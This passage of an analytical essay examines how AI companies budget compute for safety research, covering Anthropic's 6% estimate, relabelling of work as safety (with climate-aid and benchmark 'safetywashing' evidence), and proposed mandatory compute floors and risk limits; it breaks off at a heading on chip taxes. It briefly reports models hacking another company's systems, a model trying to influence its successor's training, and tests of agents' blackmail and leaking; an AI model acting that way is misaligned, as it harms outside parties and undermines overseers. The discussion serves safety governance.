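Spending on serving paying customers more than doubled, while spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold. These figures don't list safety research separately. If it had stayed at about $120 million, its share of spending on training, research and internal use would have fallen from 10% to 2%, and the accounts would not show it.

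Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides to split compute between training, research and customers. In the filing Gan quotes, the company says it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic would therefore need to record compute by workload before an auditor could check a safety budget.

Shareholders will have little say over the safety budget. According to thezvi, a single special share gives the founders as a group 50.1% of the votes on ordinary questions. That protects safety research from investors who would rather sell the compute to customers, but investors who care about safety also could not stop the founders from cutting it.

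### The 6% estimate

A month earlier, Anthropic had published the share of its AI research compute that went to safety, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The post proposes that AI companies report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate their compute. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the share was about 6% in a sample week in July 2026. For research carried out by AI itself, it was 12%. Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* gives the week as 13 to 20 July.

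This 6% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 20%, which is a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by one date, to be used over four years. The 6% is a share of the compute Anthropic used for research in one week. If research accounts for about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute, as the last row of its accounts suggests, safety received roughly 4% of the total. That estimate is approximate because the row includes internal use as well as research and covers six months rather than one week.

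Safety's share of compute in a single week can also mislead. If safety research uses 6 units of compute every week, and capability research uses 94 units during a large training run but 54 between runs, safety's share is 6% during the run and 10% between runs, even though the safety team does the same amount of work. A company could therefore make its safety budget look much larger or smaller by choosing which week to publish.

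According to Gan, Anthropic sorted the work using best-effort labels. Soni reports that Anthropic considers the 6% conservative because it counted compute that served safety and capability equally as capability work. If a tenth of research compute served both purposes equally, counting half of it as safety work would raise the safety share from 6% to 11%. But the people who label the work may overstate how much their own projects serve safety, and the published figure doesn't show how often an independent reader would agree with them.

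News reports describe the number differently. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says that 6 to 12% of compute went to safety monitoring, which is a narrower category than safety work. Monitoring AI agents as they write code helps keep a company safe, but it doesn't necessarily produce research.

The higher figure for AI-led research implies that human-led research was less focused on safety than the average. If AI led a quarter of the research, measured by compute, and 12% of that went to safety, then an overall average of 6% means that only 4% of the rest did. Safety tasks may be easier to hand to AI, or AI-led projects may use less compute on large training runs. One week of data is not enough to test either explanation.

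Anthropic says it will let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures like these, but the public may not see all the evidence behind their conclusions. An earlier review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and did not audit the safety budget (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

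Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason to hide a training method but a much weaker one to hide the percentage of compute spent on safety, which reveals little about how to build a model and which Anthropic has already published once.

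Comparable figures for other companies are harder to find. Estimates cited by Gan put research and development at about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, but they don't separate safety from other research. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how much of ai labs research is safety*, provides an outside count of publications, using an AI model to classify the titles of research published by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It warns against comparing DeepMind directly with the other two, because adding a paper to an index is not the same as featuring a post on a company's website. Such a count is also a poor measure of compute, since a paper that needed one laptop counts as much as one that needed thousands of chips.

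### The companies' case for discretion

After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended a different approach to safety. Kahn reports that they wanted to emphasize testing models under development much more than theories about controlling future ones. They called for "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities".

Researchers learn things from a powerful model that they could not learn from a weak one, and a model that reliably follows instructions is often both safer and more useful. If safety and capabilities work are this closely connected, a fixed boundary between their budgets could separate people who should be working together.

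But the same argument makes it easy to cut safety work that has no commercial use. A company can close a team that studies future systems, improve its current product, and say that its commitment to safety hasn't changed. The argument also makes it harder for a company to justify spending less. In Gan's model, safety research that also improves capability costs customers less and causes less delay, so the company can afford more of it.

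Companies also argue that discretion lets them respond quickly. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic says in its registration statement that it has delayed releases and limited access to new models so that safety measures could keep up. A budget written a year in advance could not have set the right amount of compute for such events.

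This is a good argument against a fixed amount or a narrow list of projects, but a minimum share would not have prevented either response. A company that reserves 5% of its compute for safety can still use 15% while it fixes a dangerous fault. A minimum restricts managers only when they want to use less, for instance because they have run out of good safety projects. A pause doesn't necessarily increase safety research, since managers can use the idle chips to serve customers.

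Companies also cite competition as a reason to keep their options open. According to thezvi's reading of the registration statement, Anthropic will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also expects its measurements, including compute allocation, to change if companies coordinate. A company that moves compute from capability to safety on its own may lose customers and influence to less careful rivals. Safety's current share of compute is therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic's managers would choose without competitors, and they could cut it if competition became fiercer.

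OpenAI's flex compute was supposed to provide the quick response that companies cite in favour of discretion. If Kahn's sources are right, managers used that discretion to refuse the safety team's requests. A company that wants outsiders to trust its judgement could publish how much compute its safety teams requested and received each quarter. Teams might inflate their requests once the figures were public, so the company would also need to explain its larger refusals.

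## Relabelling: when other work counts as safety research

Ring-fenced money protects safety research only if it is spent on safety research, and the recipients who label the work benefit if more of it counts. Foreign aid offers some of the clearest data on how such labelling can go wrong. Rich countries have promised poorer ones money to adapt to climate change, and they label their own projects to show that they are keeping the promise.

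### Aid for climate adaptation

Donor governments give each aid project they report to the OECD a score for climate change adaptation. A 2 means adaptation is the principal objective, so the donor would not have funded the project otherwise. A 1 means adaptation is a "significant" objective. The project has other main aims, but the donor designed or adjusted it to help with adaptation. A 0 means the project doesn't target adaptation. The OECD checks these scores only occasionally.

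In *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised* (2017), Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues rescored all 5,200 projects that donors had scored 1 or 2 for 2012. They read each project's title and description and applied the OECD's rules, which require the project's documents to state the adaptation objective explicitly. They found no such objective in 3,444 projects, or 66%, and could not classify another 439 because the descriptions lacked detail. About a quarter of the projects appeared genuine, accounting for $2.35 billion of the $10.1 billion that donors claimed. The rejected projects included the redevelopment of a resort on the Pacific island of Niue.

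The officials who scored the projects may have known more about them than the short descriptions show, and Weikmans and colleagues had the resources for only one round of coding. But 2012 doesn't seem to have been an unusual year. In *Are international climate aid really climate-related?*, Bayramoglu, Neumann-Noel and Dequet (2023) used text-analysis software and hand coding for 2002 to 2018 and judged 67.8% of adaptation projects to be mislabelled.

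Most of the mislabelled projects in the 2012 data dealt with related subjects. According to Weikmans and colleagues, 56% dealt with other environmental problems and 14% aimed to cut emissions, while 28% had no apparent connection to climate or the environment. Over 70% of the projects that donors had given the looser score of 1 were questionable, compared with more than a third of those scored 2.

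Some of this mislabelling probably comes from haste, or from confusion among staff who know little about climate. Politics may also play a part. Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2011), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, tested whether governments mislabel aid to please voters. According to Weikmans and colleagues, the study found more mislabelling where governments were under more pressure to act on climate change. Bayramoglu and colleagues found support for the electoral explanation only among less wealthy donors.

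Australia's aid records show existing projects being relabelled as climate adaptation. In *Assessing Australia's allocation of climate adaptation aid*, Wood and Leng (2025) followed individual projects from year to year. The share of Australian projects with a "significant" adaptation objective rose from 6% in 2018 to 24% in 2019 and 56% in 2023, although the total aid budget did not grow to match. About 45% of the projects with that label in 2019 had been listed as unrelated to adaptation a year earlier. One was a transport programme in Papua New Guinea, begun in 2016. Australia has spent $229 million on it since changing its label in 2019, but the programme's published description did not change.

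Wood and Leng doubt that so many projects could have changed in a single year, though they can't prove why Australia relabelled them. The label also became a worse guide to need. Projects in countries more vulnerable to climate change were, if anything, more likely to have it before 2019, but less likely afterwards.

An earmark for AI safety creates a similar temptation. Suppose a funder tells the AI institute to raise its safety spending from $5 million to $10 million or lose its grant. The institute could move $5 million from other work, or it could relabel $5 million of its current projects as safety research, which is easy to do plausibly when the definition is vague.

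### Two projects near the line

The boundary of AI safety is harder to draw than that of climate adaptation, because the same work can make a model safer and more powerful. Training on human preferences is the standard example. People choose the answers they prefer from a model, and the developer trains it to produce more like those. The model becomes more obedient because people prefer answers that follow their instructions, and more useful because they prefer answers that are correct and well written. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) warns that developers who train on such preferences may simply be making models more intelligent, because users prefer smarter ones.

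A test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to repeat whatever answer the user seems to want, raises a different problem. The test exposes a fault without changing any model, so it doesn't directly make a model more capable or safer. Nobody is better protected if the developer ignores the result, and fixing the fault gives customers a more reliable product. A funder could reasonably call both projects safety research, or wait to see what happens next before deciding about either.

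### How *Safetywashing* tested the benchmarks

Researchers often support a claim that their work improves safety by citing a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe *Safetywashing* as the first systematic study of whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress, a form of relabelling.

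They began by giving each model a capabilities score. They took 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted more just because its scores were more spread out. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. If B is the table and PC₁ is the list of weights, the score of model i is

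(B · PC₁)ᵢ.

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models studied. It ranged from −7.56 for a small Qwen model to 4.85 for a large Mixtral model.

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by safety and by capabilities score and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. They reversed some safety scores so that a higher number always meant a safer model. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and the researchers treat anything below 0.4 as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

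| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of demographic groups | 0.33 |
| GCG attacks | Resistance to automatically generated attacks | −0.28 |
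| MACHIAVELLI | Avoidance of harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Refusal to echo the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology section | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. Many also tracked the compute used to train the models. TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 0.83 with training compute, so a company could probably raise its score just by training a larger model.

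The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, for which lower is better. If c is the model's confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence, the Brier score is the average of

(p − c)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. One that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence is no better calibrated, but it gets a better (lower) score of 0.09. Across the language models in the study, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a metric based on the first term alone had a correlation of 0.20. A developer who wanted to present higher accuracy as better calibration could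 report the Brier score.

### What a correlation can show

A high correlation suggests that ordinary progress will improve a benchmark score without any special effort, which gives a safety funder a reason to spend its money elsewhere. But it doesn't show that every project using the benchmark is capability research. The correlation is measured across different models, whereas a researcher may test a new method on one model and hold everything else constant. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can work well for such comparisons, but they object that researchers tend to stop following such conventions once a benchmark becomes popular.

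The correlation could also arise partly because the companies with the most compute do the most safety training. Capable models would then score well because of safety research, and cutting that research would lower their scores.

A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero. With only 26 models, even a real correlation of 0.3 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

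Negative correlations between capability and safety scores also need careful interpretation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that evaluators may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can help with weapon design and GPT-2 cannot. The correlation for WMDP is strongly negative because the benchmark gives a model a lower safety score for knowing more. This shows that capability can create danger, but it doesn't show that developers of capable models have neglected safety.

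### Tests on newer models

Later studies support the warning about labels but make it harder to rely on any single correlation. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model must decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Models' headline scores on R-Judge correlated at 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But the share of harmless records they correctly recognised, calculated from the same answers, correlated with MMLU at only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models tested, which shows that correlations from small samples can be very misleading.

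Wang and colleagues also found that a model could score well on R-Judge without judging anything. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets a headline score of 2π/(1 + π). On R-Judge, π is 0.527, so such a model would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

More knowledgeable models did worse (a correlation of −0.44) on another of Wang and colleagues' tests, which measured whether a model avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Like the sycophancy result, this is evidence against assuming that greater capability will by itself make models safe. The team ran each model once per benchmark and treats all its analyses as exploratory.

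In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Safety benchmarks described as measuring the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. One version of BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet companies often report it as their only bias result when they release a model. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind for presenting a similar BBQ score as a safety measure, although the test's creators had included the questions behind that score only for comparison.

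### Four ways to classify research

A funder can classify a project by what the researchers intend. The OECD's figures on research budgets roughly follow this approach, classifying spending by the funder's main purpose. Funders can easily ask about intent before work begins, and they can apply this test to theory and other research that produces no benchmark score. But applicants can game it by describing the same project differently. Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the causes of safetywashing, along with public relations and a habit of treating anything by a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research. A company could exploit that habit by moving a capability project into its safety department. A sincere researcher can also be wrong about what a project will do.

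Classifying projects by topic relies less on the applicant's word. The funder publishes a list of subjects, such as robustness to attack or the monitoring of AI systems, and an outside expert checks whether each project fits. Researchers can still lobby to have their subject listed, and a company can choose the projects within a listed subject that most help its product. "Robustness" covers both resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, and ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult language questions. In Ren and colleagues' data, ANLI correlated with capability at 0.82, while the jailbreak tests correlated negatively. Lists also go out of date, because a test that exposes a distinct weakness in one generation of models may measure only general ability in the next.

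Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers report how much their method improves a safety metric and how much it improves general capability. They call the effect on general capability the method's capabilities externalities. The method should improve safety by more than the capability gain would by default. Both also worked on *Safetywashing*, which applies a similar idea to benchmarks.

Suppose each extra percentage point of accuracy normally improves a model's detection of unusual inputs by half a point. The table compares three hypothetical methods, with all changes in percentage points.

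| Method | Change in accuracy | Change in detection | Detection gain expected from accuracy | Additional safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A larger model | +4 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| A separate detector | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| A new training method | +4 | +5 | +2 | +3 |

The larger model is no safer than its accuracy would predict, so it doesn't count as safety research. The detector and the new training method both improve the balance between safety and capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest a more cautious standard, under which safety research should avoid raising general capability at all. Only the detector meets this standard, even though the training method has the larger additional safety gain.

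The researchers who run the measurements could game this approach by choosing a flattering safety metric, or by testing capability only on tasks their method doesn't improve. The approach also works badly for research like the sycophancy test, which would score zero in every column because it doesn't change a model. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves say that requiring all safety work to reduce risk directly is too simple. Since nobody can measure an effect before the research is done, the method is better for checking a portfolio than for choosing grants.

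The easiest way to estimate how much of a company's research is safety work is to sort its publications by title. *How much of ai labs research is safety* does this for 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, published up to the end of 2025. Safety's share of Anthropic's posts fell clearly over time, while OpenAI's and DeepMind's shares seemed to rise slightly. Commenters pointed out that the count had missed a separate Anthropic website for alignment research. One also noted that leading companies rarely publish research that improves their best models. If a company does 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects but publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the capability projects, safety makes up 40% of its publications but 10% of its work.

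A company's communications staff could inflate a title count without involving the researchers. They could publish one safety project as three posts, or retitle a paper on better reasoning as one on "reliable" reasoning. Counting spending or compute instead would remove the benefit of splitting up a project, but somebody would still have to label the work, as Anthropic did for its 6% estimate.

### When a strict definition excludes useful work

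Rules that keep out relabelled work can also keep out research that safety needs. The clearest case is scalable oversight, the effort to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Ren and colleagues found that scores on two datasets common in this field closely track capability, and they argue that many of its methods are repackaged ways to improve general performance. But they also give the argument for the field, which is that people need some way to tell whether AI-written code that no human can fully understand contains a hidden danger. A method for doing this might also help the system write better code, in which case a rule against any capability gain would exclude it.

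The study's evidence is more about the field's tests than the field's aim. A dataset of hard science questions may be a poor measure of oversight even if oversight is essential. A funder could respond by paying for better tests, such as ones that measure how often a human supervisor catches errors planted by a more capable system.

Hendrycks and Mazeika reply to a related objection, that some safety problems can't be studied without first advancing capability. They argue that many other safety problems need attention, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to produce more capable models. This is an argument about additionality, meaning whether the money funds work that wouldn't happen otherwise. A company that sells a chatbot already has good reason to pay for training on human preferences, so safety money spent there may mostly replace the company's own. The argument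 is weaker for research that would help both safety and capability but is too slow or uncertain for a company to fund.

A funder can count only part of a project as safety research. Several development banks count only the parts of a project that target climate adaptation, according to Weikmans and colleagues, who favour this approach over counting the whole cost. If a $1 million project spends $300,000 on testing whether supervisors can catch a model's errors and the rest on making the model better at coding, a funder could count $300,000. The project can still receive safety money, but it is harder to use a small safety component to justify a large budget. Dividing the cost still requires judgement, and it works poorly when one experiment serves both purposes.

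Weikmans and colleagues also want the recipient country and an international committee to confirm each donor's label. For AI research, a funder could ask reviewers with no stake in the result to classify a random sample of projects without seeing the applicants' labels. Before announcing an earmark, it could also record how the recipient classifies its existing projects. If the recipient later reports that its safety spending has doubled, the funder can check, as Wood and Leng did for Australia, how much of the increase comes from projects that were already running under another name.

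## Mandatory minimum shares of compute for safety research

Managers who control a company's safety budget can cut it whenever other work seems more urgent. A government could limit that power by requiring every leading AI company to use at least a fixed share of its compute for safety research. This minimum would resemble the American set-asides for genome ethics and small-business research, but would apply to private companies' resources instead of a public budget.

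### A third of research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the paper in May 2024. It argues that companies can't solve safety problems simply by training bigger models, and cites estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety.

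The one-third share applies to the research budget, which covers salaries and data as well as compute but excludes the cost of serving customers. If research uses two-thirds of a company's compute, as it roughly does at Anthropic, a third of research compute is about 22% of the company's total compute. To reach a third, Anthropic would have to raise safety's share of research compute more than fivefold from the 6% it estimated for one week in July 2026.

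The purpose includes interpretability and human oversight of AI, but also reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities, and building defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. This is broad enough that a company could meet much of the target with security products it already planned to sell.

Bengio and colleagues don't propose any way to enforce the share, such as an auditor, a deadline or a penalty for missing it. They want governments to require outside audits, license the most capable systems and hold developers liable for harm, but those measures concern the risks of the models.

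### The AI Futures Project's floors

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further in *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper responds to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. The group mainly aims to slow that research, and its plan includes a minimum share of compute for safety research.

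Under the proposal's example figures, each company would use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for capability research. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to non-profits that work on AI safety.

The 25% floor is stricter than the third that Bengio and colleagues want because it applies to all compute, including what customers use. Safety would receive five-sixths of the 30% that remains for research.

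The AI Futures Project would first require companies to devote about 5% of their compute to safety research, a share small enough that it would do little harm if they used it all on capabilities. The government would adjust the rules until the research seemed to improve safety without advancing capabilities much, then raise the minimum to 25%. It would also measure the companies' best models, including unreleased ones, and change the shares if capabilities advanced too fast.

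Auditors with access similar to that of trusted employees would check how each company used its compute. They would have to look closely at the customer share, because a company could let an outside firm generate training data with its model and then buy the data. That firm would count as a customer even though its work served capability research. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers.

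### Why companies would have to publish

Many projects serve both safety and capability, so a regulator would struggle to judge their purpose. The AI Futures Project would instead have auditors check that the company has published the work.

Suppose a company spends $10 million on compute to develop a new training method that would win it $30 million of business from its rivals. If it keeps the method secret, it gains $20 million. If it has to publish, its rivals can copy the method, so the company may win no extra business and lose the $10 million.

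This incentive is weaker when a floor already obliges the company to spend the compute on published work, because it spends the $10 million whichever project it chooses. Publishing a training method that makes everyone's models cheaper to run gives the company no advantage over rivals, but may still help it more than a safety study with no commercial use. Auditors would therefore still need to watch for capability projects.

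The AI Futures Project concedes that publication can also make the safety research worse. A company might keep its latest code and algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, and researchers would then study systems that differ from the ones the company uses.

The group's compromise would require publication of all results and of all code, except code approved for withholding, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure the company didn't redact any progress on capabilities.

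The AI Futures Project also considers letting companies keep the research private. Auditors would then check that it was safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by applying the findings to its main models. This would protect the company's secrets, but auditors would have to judge the research's purpose, which the publication rule makes unnecessary.

### Gan's model of who gives up the compute

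More compute for safety means less for customers or capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model to work out which should get less. The paper, from November 2026, is unreviewed. Its results depend on assumed hazards, so they aren't estimates of the actual chance of catastrophe.

The model divides a company's compute into three shares:

x + s + i = 1,

where x goes to capability research, s to safety research and i to customers. Gan assumes starting shares of 50%, 5% and 45%. With these shares, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. Its total compute doubles every six months.

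The speed of capability progress rises with the square root of the compute used for it. Halving the share of compute that goes to capability research therefore cuts the speed by about 29% and delays the end of the 18-month period by 4.1 months. Stronger models also make further research faster.

Safety research builds up knowledge, S, that reduces all later risk. At the starting shares of compute, half of the learning comes from studying models the company already uses, so it needs no dedicated compute. The other half rises with the square root of safety research's share, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% increases total learning by about a fifth.

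The risk of catastrophe per month is

(h + ku)e⁻ˢ,

where u is the speed of capability progress. The term h is the danger of operating a model of a given capability for a month, and k is the danger of each step to a more capable one. Both rise as models improve. Slower progress adds to the time spent at each dangerous level but gives safety knowledge longer to accumulate beforehand. If H is the total of this risk over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ.

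A regulator tries to minimize that chance under two limits. The first is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, which represents the threat that a rival will catch up. The second, the service budget, caps how much value customers may lose. Gan's main example sets this cap at 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months.

The service's value to customers also rises with the square root of compute, so cutting their share from 45% to i reduces that value by a fraction 1 − √(i/0.45). Setting this equal to 11.5% gives a customer share of 35.2%. If capability research keeps its 50%, safety can have the remaining 14.8%.

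That constant share reduces the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to the 58% mentioned earlier, and using more of the safety compute early reduces it to 51%. If the assumed starting risk is 25%, using more of the safety compute early reduces it to 14%.

### When capability research should contribute

Moving a percentage point of compute from customers to safety research does not delay any capability. Taking it from capability research instead reduces risk by 25% more than taking it from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to grow, but it delays the end of the period by about three days. Customers therefore wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will no longer need once the period ends.

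Gan compares the reduction in risk per unit of value that customers lose. Capability research should contribute when

R₁/c₁ > R₂/c₂,

where R₁ and c₁ are the reduction in risk and the cost to customers of taking compute from capability research, and R₂ and c₂ are the same quantities when customers give it up. The cost c₁ depends on how much of the freed compute customers can use at the end.

Customers and capability research are equally good sources of extra safety compute if customers can use 63.5% of all compute once capability research ends. If they can use 95%, delay loses a lot of value, and the extra compute should come from customers. If they can use only 45%, for instance because the chips suit training better than serving customers, capability research should contribute too.

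That threshold varies a lot with the assumptions, as the table shows. A threshold above 100% means that capability research should contribute no matter how much compute customers can use.

| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Halving research compute halves the speed of progress | 41.1% |
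| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Extra compute loses value to customers much faster | 239.9% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of the value of their service | 106.5% |
| The period lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 60.9% |

When capability research starts with a large share of compute, losing one percentage point barely slows it. If most safety learning needs no dedicated compute, extra compute helps it little and extra time helps more. A larger service budget raises the threshold because each further unit lost matters more to customers who have already lost many.

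Gan concludes from Anthropic's accounts that the company's capability research should contribute, because at least 73% of its spending on compute in early 2026 was not for paying customers. This conclusion requires capability research's share to be above 64%, but the 73% also includes free users, safety research and the company's internal use. Excluding free users lowers the figure to about 66%, and excluding safety research as well could bring it below 64%, so the accounts don't show whether capability research exceeds the threshold.

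### When safety work also advances capability

Gan also tests rules that a regulator must choose before knowing how safety research will work. In one case, each unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does. A fixed safety share of 14.5% then leaves a 58.7% chance of catastrophe, barely more than the 58.1% without this side effect.

The larger loss comes from requiring less safety compute than the regulator could have. The side effect lowers the cost to customers, so a regulator who had known about it could have required more safety compute and reduced the risk to about 53%. Gan counts the 5.4 percentage points of extra risk as the loss from not knowing. When safety work doesn't advance capability, uncertainty about how well it works adds at most 0.3 points in the main calculations.

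The assumptions about safety research matter much more for the level of risk. Gan bases the productivity of safety research on an example in which the AI Futures Project judges that careful regulation could reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start. If such a pause reduced the risk only to 50%, the best schedule that takes compute from customers would leave a 58% chance of catastrophe instead of 51%. The model also covers only one company, and assumes that it has no interests of its own and obeys the regulator.

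Gan's equations also give a rough estimate of the effect of the AI Futures Project's floors. If capability research fell from 50% to 5% of compute for the whole period, the period would last about 33 months instead of 18, a delay of about 15 months that exceeds the 12-month limit. But the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% safety share would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute spent on capability research. In that case, the period would last about 28 months, a delay of about 10 months.

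### The floors against the four routes of diversion

A floor prevents some of the substitution that weakens earmarked grants. It applies to all of a company's compute rather than to a single gift, so the company can't offset new safety compute by withdrawing what it already provided. As with other fixed shares, though, only the amount above the existing level is additional. Anthropic's safety share is roughly 4%, so a 25% floor would add about 21 percentage points and a 5% trial floor about one.

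A company could also cut safety spending that isn't compute. It might leave posts on the safety team unfilled, or stop funding outside researchers, and still meet the floor by running long experiments that need little other spending. A regulator that wanted total safety effort to rise would therefore need to add a matching rule on staff or money.

A mandatory minimum blocks reallocation more directly than other forms of diversion, because managers can no longer move the reserved compute when a product is late. As with a voluntary pledge, the regulator would still have to define the total compute used to calculate the share and the period over which it is measured. The total should include chips that the company rents or uses through a partner.

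Relabelling would be harder than under a private budget, because outside researchers could read the work. But a company could still exaggerate how much compute a published experiment used. Auditors might miss the exaggeration because the trial floor may be smaller than the 6% error that Dean and Larsen expect.

The government could withdraw the minimum share. The AI Futures Project wants officials to be able to adjust the shares as they learn, and says the United States could speed up AI development again if China were about to take the lead. Both are sensible reasons for flexibility, but that flexibility means safety research could lose its compute just as competition became most intense. Congress could protect part of that compute by writing a low minimum into law and letting an agency change only the amount above it.

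### Limits on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run limit on risk would be better than fixed shares of compute. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require the company to keep that average below a maximum, such as 1% a month.

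That example is lenient. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the total risk would be about 42% after 18 months and 60% after 30. A policy that slowed AI development would therefore need a lower monthly limit to avoid adding to the total risk. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A risk limit rewards companies for anything that makes their work safer. A company that caught a model trying to influence its successor's training could lower its assessed risk by taking the model out of use, but would get no credit for this under a compute floor. The AI Futures Project also objects that a constant share provides most of its extra time early on, when models are less dangerous and less useful for safety research.

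But a risk limit may do little for basic research. A company can stay under this month's limit by monitoring its models more closely, while a study that might produce useful results in three years doesn't lower its measured risk now. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this weakness. A funder that cares mainly about long-term safety research therefore has a reason to want a compute floor, even if a risk limit is better at preventing accidents.

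The AI Futures Project also suggests restricting companies to models at least nine months old for AI research. This would slow automated research without reserving any compute for safety, but the government could combine it with a minimum share for safety research.

### Moving resources only after a threshold

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, proposes that the government identify the kinds of automated AI research that could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to less dangerous work.

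That work could be safety research, but it could also be serving customers, developing applications or making society more resilient to AI, so a company could comply without doing any more safety research. Fist and colleagues want CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to write guidelines that include a suitable balance between capability and safety research, but they don't propose a figure.

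They judge policies by five criteria. A policy should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and cost little or bring other benefits if the risks prove small. It also shouldn't penalise cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that is likely to misuse its power. A permanent 25% minimum would probably fail the low-cost criterion, while a 5% trial might meet it.

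The conditional approach avoids funding research on a danger that may never arrive. But companies need time to hire safety researchers and design experiments, so compute that becomes available only after a company crosses a threshold may come too late. A small permanent minimum share that rises at that point would keep a research team ready at a modest cost.

Fist and colleagues also want CAISI to contract directly with AI companies, for example to subsidise compute for alignment teams. Without a rule on its own spending, a company could use the subsidy to replace money it would otherwise have spent on that compute, as it could with any other earmarked grant.

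### A tax on chips

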